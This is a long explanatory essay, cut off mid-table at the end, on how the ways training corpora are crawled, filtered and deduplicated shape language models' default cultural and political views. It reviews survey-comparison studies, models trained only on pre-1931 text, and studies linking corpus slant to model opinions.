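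The choice of what to study reflects somebody's priorities. Economists can measure employment fairly cheaply because governments collect the data, but few governments record whether families enjoy their free time. A model trained on the resulting papers will have learned much more about jobs than about free time. If a council asks it for the main considerations in a decision, the model may list jobs first, even if everything on the list is true.

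Technical vocabulary can have a similar effect. Labour statistics in Britain classify a parent who looks after children full-time and isn't seeking paid work as "economically inactive". The term has an exact definition, and a statistician can use it without thinking that such parents are idle, but it still describes them by the paid work they don't do. Sometimes a whole profession has presented a moral judgement as a finding. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and psychiatrists before then wrote papers on its causes and treatment in the same clinical prose they used for any illness. A model trained only on those papers would learn "patient" and "treatment" as the ordinary words for the subject.

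## Whose writing gets into the corpus, and whose is left out?

Before 1973, gay men and women also wrote about their own lives, in letters, diaries and small magazines. A model trained only on psychiatric journals would learn from none of this writing, and a model trained on the web would learn only from what somebody later typed up or scanned. What a model learns about a subject therefore depends on a series of selections that determine which writing reaches the corpus. For Olmo 3, those selections left only about one web document in 80. Developers rarely intend these selections to favour anyone's views, but most of the selections remove some people's writing more often than other people's.

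### From the author to the crawler

The first selection happens before any developer chooses text. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were not using the internet. Internet users also contribute very unequally. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 percent of that group's tweets. Even a complete copy of the public web would therefore contain little writing by people who lack internet access or who mostly read.

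Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that collects pages by following links, gives priority to sites that many other sites link to. The crawler doesn't log in, so it misses private messages and closed groups. The archive is likely to include an advice columnist's reply to a worried mother, but not a phone message from the mother's sister giving the same advice.

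Site owners can also ask crawlers not to collect their pages, using a file called robots.txt, and reputable crawlers comply. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found that these restrictions had risen sharply within a year. They fully covered about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, and over 28 percent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers don't usually read, restricted 45 percent of C4.

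These refusals probably change the mix of writers. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has a reason to block crawlers, but a company that wants people to read its press releases does not. (The same is true of governments that publish news to persuade.)

Text from a site that blocks AI crawlers can still enter a corpus when another site quotes it. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined a corpus of educational web pages that excluded sites blocking AI crawlers, such as those of OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. The corpus still contained long verbatim passages from the *New York Times*, the news site Medical Xpress and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. One passage came from a billionaire's article about protecting wild places, which the entertainment site UNILAD had quoted. A local court report is much less likely to enter a corpus this way, since few other sites would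 quote it.

### What the filters remove

Developers then discard most of what the crawler collected, often starting by filtering pages by web address alone. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identified adult content using a list of about 3.7 million entries from a collection that schools use to control internet access. The list also covers several social networks, because their users may post adult material. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and found that common lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms. A blog can therefore be left out of a corpus because of what other users posted on the same platform.

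Other filters are based on the text itself. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge and colleagues, describes the filters that produced C4 from an April 2019 crawl. A page had to contain at least five sentences, and a language-identification program had to rate it at least 99% likely to be in English. The filters deleted lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and whole pages that contained any word from a public list of obscene words. A page that mixes English with Hindi could fail the language test, and a poem without full stops would lose most of its lines.

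The word list did the most damage of these rules. Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6 percent in White-aligned English. A statistical model assigned these dialect labels, so they describe a document's wording, not its author. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Only about a third of the removed documents that the team examined were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine or law.

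A quality filter usually scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text included Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* in 2022 and applied it to articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. These higher scores are not good evidence of better journalism, because the filter also failed to separate reliable news sites from unreliable ones, so its scores did not track accuracy.

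The largest audit of this kind, *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024), collected 10.3 million self-descriptions by website creators. It extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations, and tested ten quality and language filters. Some of the quality filters worked much like topic filters, and the language filters missed English pages from some parts of the world.

Many recent corpora use filters that favour explanatory writing. For FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024 and still in use, a language model rated sample pages on how useful they would be for teaching schoolchildren. The developers then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and used it to select about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. For DCLM-Baseline, which OLMo 2 and *OPEN-1B* both use, the filter's examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things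 simply. The developers kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Such a filter presumably favours a nurse's explanation of grief over a widow's diary, though readers might learn more from the diary about what grief is like. The training examples show which style a filter favours but not who writes that way, and there is less documentation of how these newer filters treat writers from different backgrounds.

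Removing duplicates can reduce the influence of a single organization or of a large group of people. If 300 local newspapers print the same agency report, the corpus may keep only one copy. If 10,000 people post the text of a petition under their own names, those posts may also be reduced to one document. A deduplicated corpus therefore reflects the number of distinct texts more than the number of people behind them. Developers then repeat some texts deliberately. Olmo 3's training, for example, repeats the web pages that its quality filter scores highest, so the filter's criteria also affect how often the model trains on a text.

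### What unequal filtering does to a majority

Suppose two groups write equally much, and a filter keeps 30 percent of group A's documents and 15 percent of group B's. Of every 100 documents from each group, 30 and 15 remain, so two-thirds of the corpus now comes from group A. More generally, if group A wrote a share a of the documents and the filter keeps fractions k_A and k_B, group A's share afterwards is

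a·k_A / (a·k_A + (1 − a)·k_B)

Each filter multiplies the ratio of group A's documents to group B's by k_A/k_B, which is 2 here. Suppose 90 percent of group A's documents and 20 percent of group B's endorse free childcare, the same rates as for the two types of author in the earlier example.

| Filters passed | Share of the corpus from group A | Share that endorses free childcare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
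| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% |

The filters in this example turn a narrow majority into a very large one, though none of them tests for opinions about childcare. Real filters are not independent, since a page that passes one test for polished prose is more likely to pass the next, and their effects on a group may also be smaller. C4's word list kept about 94 percent of documents in White-aligned English and 58 percent of those in African American English, which multiplies the ratio of the first group to the second by 1.6.

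The last column is also the best prediction when the text gives no clue about its author. Once the text shows that a member of group B is writing, the best prediction is 20 percent in every row, as long as the filters remove supporters and opponents within each group at the same rate, though the model has fewer examples to learn this from. So filtering mostly changes whose view a model gives by default, and it can weaken what the model knows about a group only when too little of the group's writing is left.

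### Whose views do models express?

Surveys let researchers compare a model's default answers with those of real populations. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine language models and compared the distribution of each model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The groups whose opinions the models matched worst included people over 65 and widowed people. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes. OpenAI's later post-trained models were closer to people who were wealthy, well educated and not religious, so at least that part of the skew cannot come from the corpus alone.

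The differences between countries were larger. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of over 94,000 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models ten questions from similar surveys. When the prompt named no country, all five gave answers typical of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

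Newer models have a similar default on questions about manners. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, are in ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave answers closer to their own ratings for the United States than to their ratings for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. On that comparison, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, so the default seems to be a model's own picture of America rather than the views of actual Americans.

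None of these tests varied the corpus, so the link to the filters is an inference. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules”* (2025) did vary the text, though only in further training. It sorted 593 novels by decade, trained models on each decade's novels, and compared their output. Women appeared in leadership roles in 8 percent of responses after training on novels from the 1950s and in 22 percent after training on novels from the 2010s. The rise was uneven, with a jump from 4 to 12 percent in the 1990s. The experiment shows that a model's portrayal of society follows the books it is trained on, although about 85 novels per decade is a small sample and fiction has its own conventions.

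### Can a prompt bring back the missing views?

Users can ask a model for a particular perspective, as when someone in Nairobi asks for a Kenyan answer, but this seems to correct a skewed default only partly. When Tao and colleagues told models to answer as a person from a given country, the GPT-4 models' answers moved closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. For the rest, naming the country didn't help or made the match worse. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues also told models to answer as members of particular American groups, and the mismatch persisted.

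The test by Eriksson and colleagues is harder, because models must estimate how societies differ on many specific points. All four models estimated the average rating for each scenario in each of the 90 societies. The estimated differences between societies were only 43 to 49 percent as large as the measured ones. The models also had trouble telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, as their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. By contrast, an earlier study of everyday norms in the United States found models more accurate than most human participants.

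For 16 societies, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the questions in the language of the local survey, which reduced the shortfall in variation by 22 to 69 percent, depending on the model. But when they asked about each of four societies in four languages, the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the models. The surveys in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

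The survey's samples were not representative, and about 70 percent of participants were students, which could explain the mismatch. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, the match hardly improved. The survey's results on belief in God and personal freedom also agreed fairly well with those of nationally representative surveys.

The models distinguished societies relatively well on kissing and flirting, but poorly on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about differences in sexual propriety, although they are cautious because they tested only 15 behaviours. This would be another case of reporting bias. It would also mean that a prompt can bring out disagreements that people argue about in print, but is less likely to bring out differences they rarely write about, such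 as where one may read a newspaper.

The results don't show whether the models lack the information or fail to use it. Better prompts and better models should help if the corpus contains a group's writing but has more writing by others. If the corpus has none of the group's writing, they can help only where the model can infer the missing views from other text.

### Models that have read only old text

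Several teams have built models from which a whole century is missing, by training them from scratch on text from before a certain year.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | Books from 1880 to 1914 | 26.5 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | Mostly books, from 1700 to 1913 | 54 billion |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | Books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 | 260 billion |

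For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) trained GPT-1914 on books from the digital library HathiTrust, at an estimated cost of $1,440. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on about 2.6 passes through its corpus. Talkie-1930, from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), is the largest of the three models, and its developers chose its cutoff date because American works from before 1931 are out of copyright.

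These models also inherit the period's omissions. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from the collections of Harvard's library, so it consists mostly of what people managed to publish and librarians thought worth keeping. Only 0.07 percent comes from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence. Poor scans cause further losses. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30 percent as efficient as training on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

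Keeping later text out is difficult. A catalogue may date every volume of a journal to the journal's first year of publication. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes misdated in this way. Modern editors also add introductions and footnotes to old books. An early version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

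The problem is worse when books have no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Classical Chinese texts that were supposed to predate 1840. His first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. After he re-dated and cleaned the collection, it still contained at least four whole books from after 1840.

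Post-training can also let in modern influence, because no assistant conversations from 1913 exist. Luo and colleagues required every answer in TypewriterLM's training conversations to use only words from a passage in an old book, plus a short list of function words. Levine and colleagues took Talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a modern model, Claude, judge its answers and converse with it. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles.

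The leaks are still small by the available measures. Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain 1,744 historical events. Under the looser of two scoring rules, the conversational Talkie explained 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it. The better-informed conversational versions of TypewriterLM explained about 20 percent before and at most 0.6 percent after. The low scores on earlier events weaken this evidence, since a model that can't explain most of what it read may also have read later material it can't explain. Luo and colleagues add that their test wouldn't detect leaked social values from after 1913.

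### How prediction worsens after the cutoff

A base model can show what it hasn't read without answering questions. The usual measure is bits per byte, which is the model's total loss on a text, converted from natural logarithms to bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier text) / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

Levine and colleagues computed this for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. For Talkie, it rises for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. TypewriterLM shows a similar rise on events from Wikipedia, beginning shortly before the model's cutoff. For the modern model Llama 3.1, it stays roughly level throughout.

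The Chinese model shows more clearly what the rise means. Liu measured its loss on court annals that historians compiled after 1840 about years before and after that date, and divided it by a modern model's loss on the same passages. This ratio was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. It climbed gradually, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s, with no sudden jump at 1840. Liu attributes the rise before 1840 to the court chronicles in the corpus, which end in 1820 because officials compiled the next set only in 1856.

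Liu then trained smaller models on different selections of text. Adding the later court records to the corpus reduced the increase from 33 to 16 percent, and the results with and without those records began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start. The model's difficulty thus depended more on which records about a period were in its corpus than on the date. By the same reasoning, a modern model would probably have more trouble predicting the lives of people whose records its corpus omits, even if they are alive today.

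### What these models say about society

Researchers have much less evidence about these models' social attitudes than about what they know. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend users. Luo and colleagues say that TypewriterLM reflects one possible worldview of 1913.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives examples from two small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase common in newspapers of the time, the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a population study and invented its figures, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province a few lines away. After the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice.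 One sample of each kind shows that the models learned the prejudice and that a suitable opening brings it out, but not how often it would appear unprompted.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave Talkie a wider range of moral questions in *Time Machine Experiments*, though their experiment was about its users. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, including one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. They then had 240 people in Britain and the United States predict how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would complete four of them. Among participants assigned to Talkie, ratings of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with a drop of only 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to GPT-5.5.

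Talkie's verdicts evidently struck people as worse than they had expected of the period. But the researchers chose one answer to each question in advance, preferring the position Talkie took most often among its coherent, guessable answers, so the experiment can't show how consistent Talkie's attitudes are. Yakura and colleagues also point out that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

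### Why modern models imitate the past poorly

A modern corpus contains many old books, so it includes the views of 1913, but more recent views outnumber them. The past is therefore a good test of whether prompting can get a model to write the way a minority of the writers in its corpus did.

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues found that prompting GPT-4o mostly failed to make it write in the style of an earlier period. They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A classifier trained to date texts mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. The much smaller GPT-1914 matched the period closely, but its writing made less sense. In a separate test that asked for the views of a writer in 1914, up to 20 percent of some models' answers included remarks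 such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer in 1914 would have made.

Further training on period text worked better but not perfectly. Expert readers asked to pick the genuine answer from four options chose it 56 percent of the time and chose the answer from a further-trained GPT-4o-mini 30 percent of the time. Chance would give 25 percent each. Underwood and colleagues concluded that training from scratch on old text was the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Leaks in Talkie and TypewriterLM have since shown that even training from scratch depends on the texts being dated accurately.

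Prompting has improved considerably since then. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, each specifying a context, such as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. On tasks that required writing a suitable passage or line of dialogue, GPT-4o scored 26.0, the conversational Talkie 32.9 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while genuine passages average 90. GPT-6 Astra's style was also typically within about four years of the requested date. Giving GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts lowered its score on the writing tasks from 68.0 to 54.3.

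The remaining errors are mostly exaggerations. Modern models fill nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them, and make female characters too pious. They exaggerate the differences between past and present, whereas Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite error with living societies: models made people too similar. One might expect either error from a writer who knows a group mainly from other people's descriptions. The models can often detect the problem, since they chose a genuine passage over their own failed answer 71 to 84 percent of the time.

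Talkie still does better on another test by Underwood and colleagues, which checked whether open models give the genuine wording a higher probability than wrong or modern alternatives. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the base version of Talkie did so 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for a version trained on web pages. So although a modern model can write a convincing answer for a Victorian, it is a poorer guide to how likely Victorians were to write it.

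## Do a model's political opinions follow its training text?

Talkie writes like somebody from before 1931 because very little of its training text is more recent. A modern corpus is much less slanted, and a modern model also goes through extensive post-training, so it is harder to tell where its political opinions come from. In the most thorough attempt so far to find out, Ceron and colleagues measured the political leanings of six training datasets and of the models trained on them, and checked whether the two matched.

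### How far the corpora lean

Ceron and colleagues studied three families of open models: Olmo 3, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. They chose families with separate training corpora so that a shared corpus couldn't explain a shared political slant. However, all three corpora include text from Common Crawl, so they aren't completely separate.

The researchers drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, then discarded non-English documents. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the researchers used that label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the researchers used Gemma's label.

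| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2's pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia's pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

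On average, 5.4 percent of documents in the pretraining and midtraining datasets leaned left or right, compared with 2.5 percent in the post-training datasets. Documents on both sides discussed the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents more often discussed minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discussed taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

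The labels contain errors. When Ceron and colleagues tested the two models on 2,923 articles from major American news sites that people had rated for slant, the models correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. On documents from an Olmo corpus, the figures were 81 and 89 percent. Because the models miss a larger share of left-leaning documents, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

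But the models also assigned a side to 14 percent of the news articles that people had rated neutral. Such mistakes matter more in a corpus, where about 94 percent of documents are neutral. The error rate must be lower there, because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a news report. But even at a 2 percent error rate, nearly a third of the documents labelled left or right would really be neutral. The test on corpus documents included no neutral ones, so it can't show how common these mistakes are or whether they more often produce left or right labels. The published confidence intervals are narrow (1.73 to 1.82 for Olmo 3's pretraining corpus) because they account only for sampling error.

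As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 news outlets with a known slant. In Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, 85 percent of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets are classed as left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would reach 79 percent. The result supports the finding that the corpus leans left, but most of the imbalance comes from the selection of outlets.

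The labels also put the politics of many countries on one left-right scale. The instructions to the two models give American examples, such as "death tax" as a right-wing term and "estate tax" as a left-wing one. When the study converts policies to left and right, it counts support for trade, alliances and international institutions as left-wing, though many left-wing parties have opposed trade agreements and NATO.

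### Comparing the text with the answers

A left or right label is too crude to compare with a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance of the dataset is

Stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

A table of counts in the paper's appendix is a useful illustration, although its labels refer to an earlier version of the Olmo corpus.

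| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 |
| Liberal society | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 |
| Liberal economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 |

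To score the models, they used the 239 statements from European voting advice sites, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version. They then correlated the dataset's eight scores with the model's eight.

| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining text | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
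| Olmo 3 after supervised finetuning | Example conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, finished chat version | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons involve Olmo 3. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and its correlation is not statistically significant. The intervals are wide because each correlation is based on only eight points.

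The match between the model's opinions and its training text already exists in the Olmo 3 base model, before any post-training, and becomes only slightly closer afterwards. The example conversations take a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining and midtraining text on five of the eight policies, and the preference pairs do on three. Probably, pretraining sets the direction and post-training reinforces it. But all of Olmo 3's datasets lean the same way, so the study can't show which stage would have more influence if their data leaned in different directions.

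A high correlation is also weaker evidence here than it looks. The left supports the policies in the first four rows of the stance table and opposes those in the last four. A model that took the left-wing side on all eight with equal firmness would score 1 on the first four and −1 on the rest. Its correlation with the scores in the table would be 0.93, even though its answers would not reflect how strongly the corpus favours or opposes each policy. The reported correlations therefore mainly show that the text and the models lean the same way. A stricter test would count every left-wing answer as positive and check whether a model is firmest on the same policies as its corpus. There is some sign of this, because law and order has the weakest stance both in the training text overall and in the models' answers.

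The correlations also don't link a model to its own corpus in particular. The scores of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and the correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997. Since Falcon2 has a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its correlation with the Pile, on which it didn't train, must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Ceron and colleagues conclude from the similarity between datasets that filtering has little effect on the direction of a corpus's politics. That is plausible, but the datasets are too similar to show whether a different corpus would have produced a model with different political opinions.

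Ceron and colleagues claim only an association between a model's political opinions and its training text. But a base model's opinions have no other obvious source, so the open question is which parts of the corpus matter. When a base model answers a questionnaire, it may draw mostly on pages that look like opinion polls or chatbot transcripts, and their political balance may differ from that of political writing in general.

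### Fifteen topics and 32 court cases

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, the corpus whose word list removed so many pages about gay and lesbian people. The remaining pages still leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, and the study found evidence that this slant carries over into models' answers. It found C4 fairly balanced on economic topics, whereas in the counts above, opponents of liberal economic policy outnumber supporters by three to one. The corpora, topics and labelling methods all differ, so the results may depend on the labelling method as much as on the text.

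*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific comparison, using 32 Supreme Court cases. It draws on a survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans per case whether they agreed with the Court's decision. In one case, the Court held that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 77 percent of Republicans but only 29 percent of Democrats agreed. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight post-trained models, collecting 30 answers per case from each. They also searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the decision.

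The political opinions of two versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those in Dolma, their training corpus. Both versions matched Dolma significantly better than they matched any group of survey respondents. This is stronger evidence than the eight policies provide, because a model that simply leaned left should also have resembled Democrats.

This evidence still isn't conclusive. Most of the models also had significant correlations with corpora they hadn't trained on. The document ratings came from Llama 3 70B, which was also one of the eight models tested. It may share habits with the others, such as siding with whatever decision a question describes. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, while Ceron and colleagues found high correlations there too.

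### Changing the text

Researchers have to change a model's training text to show that the text causes its opinions. In 2023, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' scores on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, generally moved towards the side of the added text, but usually not far.

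These scores can also move for reasons unrelated to politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that finetuning on political text shifted models' scores no differently from finetuning on neutral text. If an experiment adds only left-wing text and the scores change, the change could therefore be a side effect of training. Feng and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing left-wing with right-wing text, since such side effects should be similar for both.

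*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's models write. Each copy then debated users with assigned political profiles, and the researchers recorded how often it ended up adopting the user's position. Copies trained on Wikipedia adopted left-wing users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' positions, while copies trained on Grokipedia adopted them 1.2 points less often. In the larger Qwen3-32B, training on Grokipedia mostly removed left-wing users' advantage without reversing it.

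Since the architecture, prompts and profiles stayed the same, the choice of text must have caused the difference, though the encyclopedias may differ in style as well as in politics. The result shows that a model's politics can change with its training text. It is weaker evidence about where Qwen3's original leaning came from, because the added articles were all political and came last. In an ordinary corpus, only about one document in 20 has a political slant, and those documents are spread throughout pretraining. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a similar experiment with state-scripted Chinese news.

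### What a questionnaire measures

Most of these studies rely on a model's answers to fixed questions. The Political Compass Test offers four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no option to decline or to say that it depends. A model that would normally explain both sides has to choose one, and that choice counts as its opinion. Small changes in wording also affect scores. Kamal and colleagues found that models' scores changed when the prompt said "state your opinion" instead of "answer this question", a difference that doesn't affect people's answers.

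In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six leading models and found that most leaned left, with GPT-5.5 the most skewed, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The *Post* reported that ChatGPT gave only the left-leaning argument 80 percent of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a LessWrong post, objects that the newspaper had limited answers to 30 words of simple language, and reports that ChatGPT usually gave both sides when asked in a realistic way. Thirty words leave little room for two arguments, but Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93 percent of cases, presumably under the same limit, so the format can't explain the whole result.

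Repeating the questions solves part of the problem. If a model agrees with a statement half the time, an estimate from 30 answers will typically be off by about 9 percentage points by chance alone, and one from 2,160 answers by about 1 point. This assumes the answers are independent, but a particular wording can shift all 30 answers to it in the same direction. The 72 versions of each statement in Ceron and colleagues' study are therefore more useful than the 30 repetitions of each version.

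A model may answer a question differently when it comes up in the middle of another task, and rewording the question doesn't test for this. In experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, the writing task changed models' choices far more than paraphrasing or the randomness setting did. Answers to the question asked on its own were also not an average of the answers given in other contexts. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, against 15 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. These choices were about countries, so opinions on party politics may be more stable. Still, collecting thousands of answers to a question asked on its own gives a precise result only for questions asked that way.

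Questionnaires work worst on base models, which often fail to answer in the required form. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) argues that leanings from pretraining are also better hidden than those from post-training, because a developer can easily train a model to give a particular answer to a particular question. One alternative is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything. *Polar* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 38 models with 4,026 multiple-choice items set in American and South Korean politics. The measured bias still varied with the country, the issue and how the items were presented.

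Other researchers have models write at length and judge the result, which is closer to how people use them. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 news articles written by seven models. The articles still leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the models were given a balanced set of opinions. Forced choices alone therefore don't fully explain the left-leaning results. The slant may still depend on the language of the prompt, and Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, point out that there is little evidence on how models' political biases vary across languages. This method also requires judging thousands of texts for slant. If a language model does the judging, the labelling errors that affect measurements of a corpus can also affect measurements of the model.

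A model that writes balanced text may still have partisan leanings to draw on. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal activity along directions corresponding to political content, such as progressive advocacy. The base model began to write like an advocate, while the post-trained version kept writing balanced text. But an internal measure of partisanship shifted by the same amount in both.

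## Can a government influence a model by controlling what is published?

A government that controls its country's press affects the text available to every developer, even if it has no access to any model and no interest in AI. CSMaP's experiment with scripted Chinese news is one of six connected studies of this influence that Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The studies focus on state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for distribution.

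### Adding text and removing criticism

A government can publish more text of its own, and it can reduce criticism by deleting it or making people afraid to write it. Suppose a country's writers, left alone, would produce 60 articles in favour of a policy and 40 against it.

| What the government does | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Adds 100 scripted articles | 160 | 40 | 80% |
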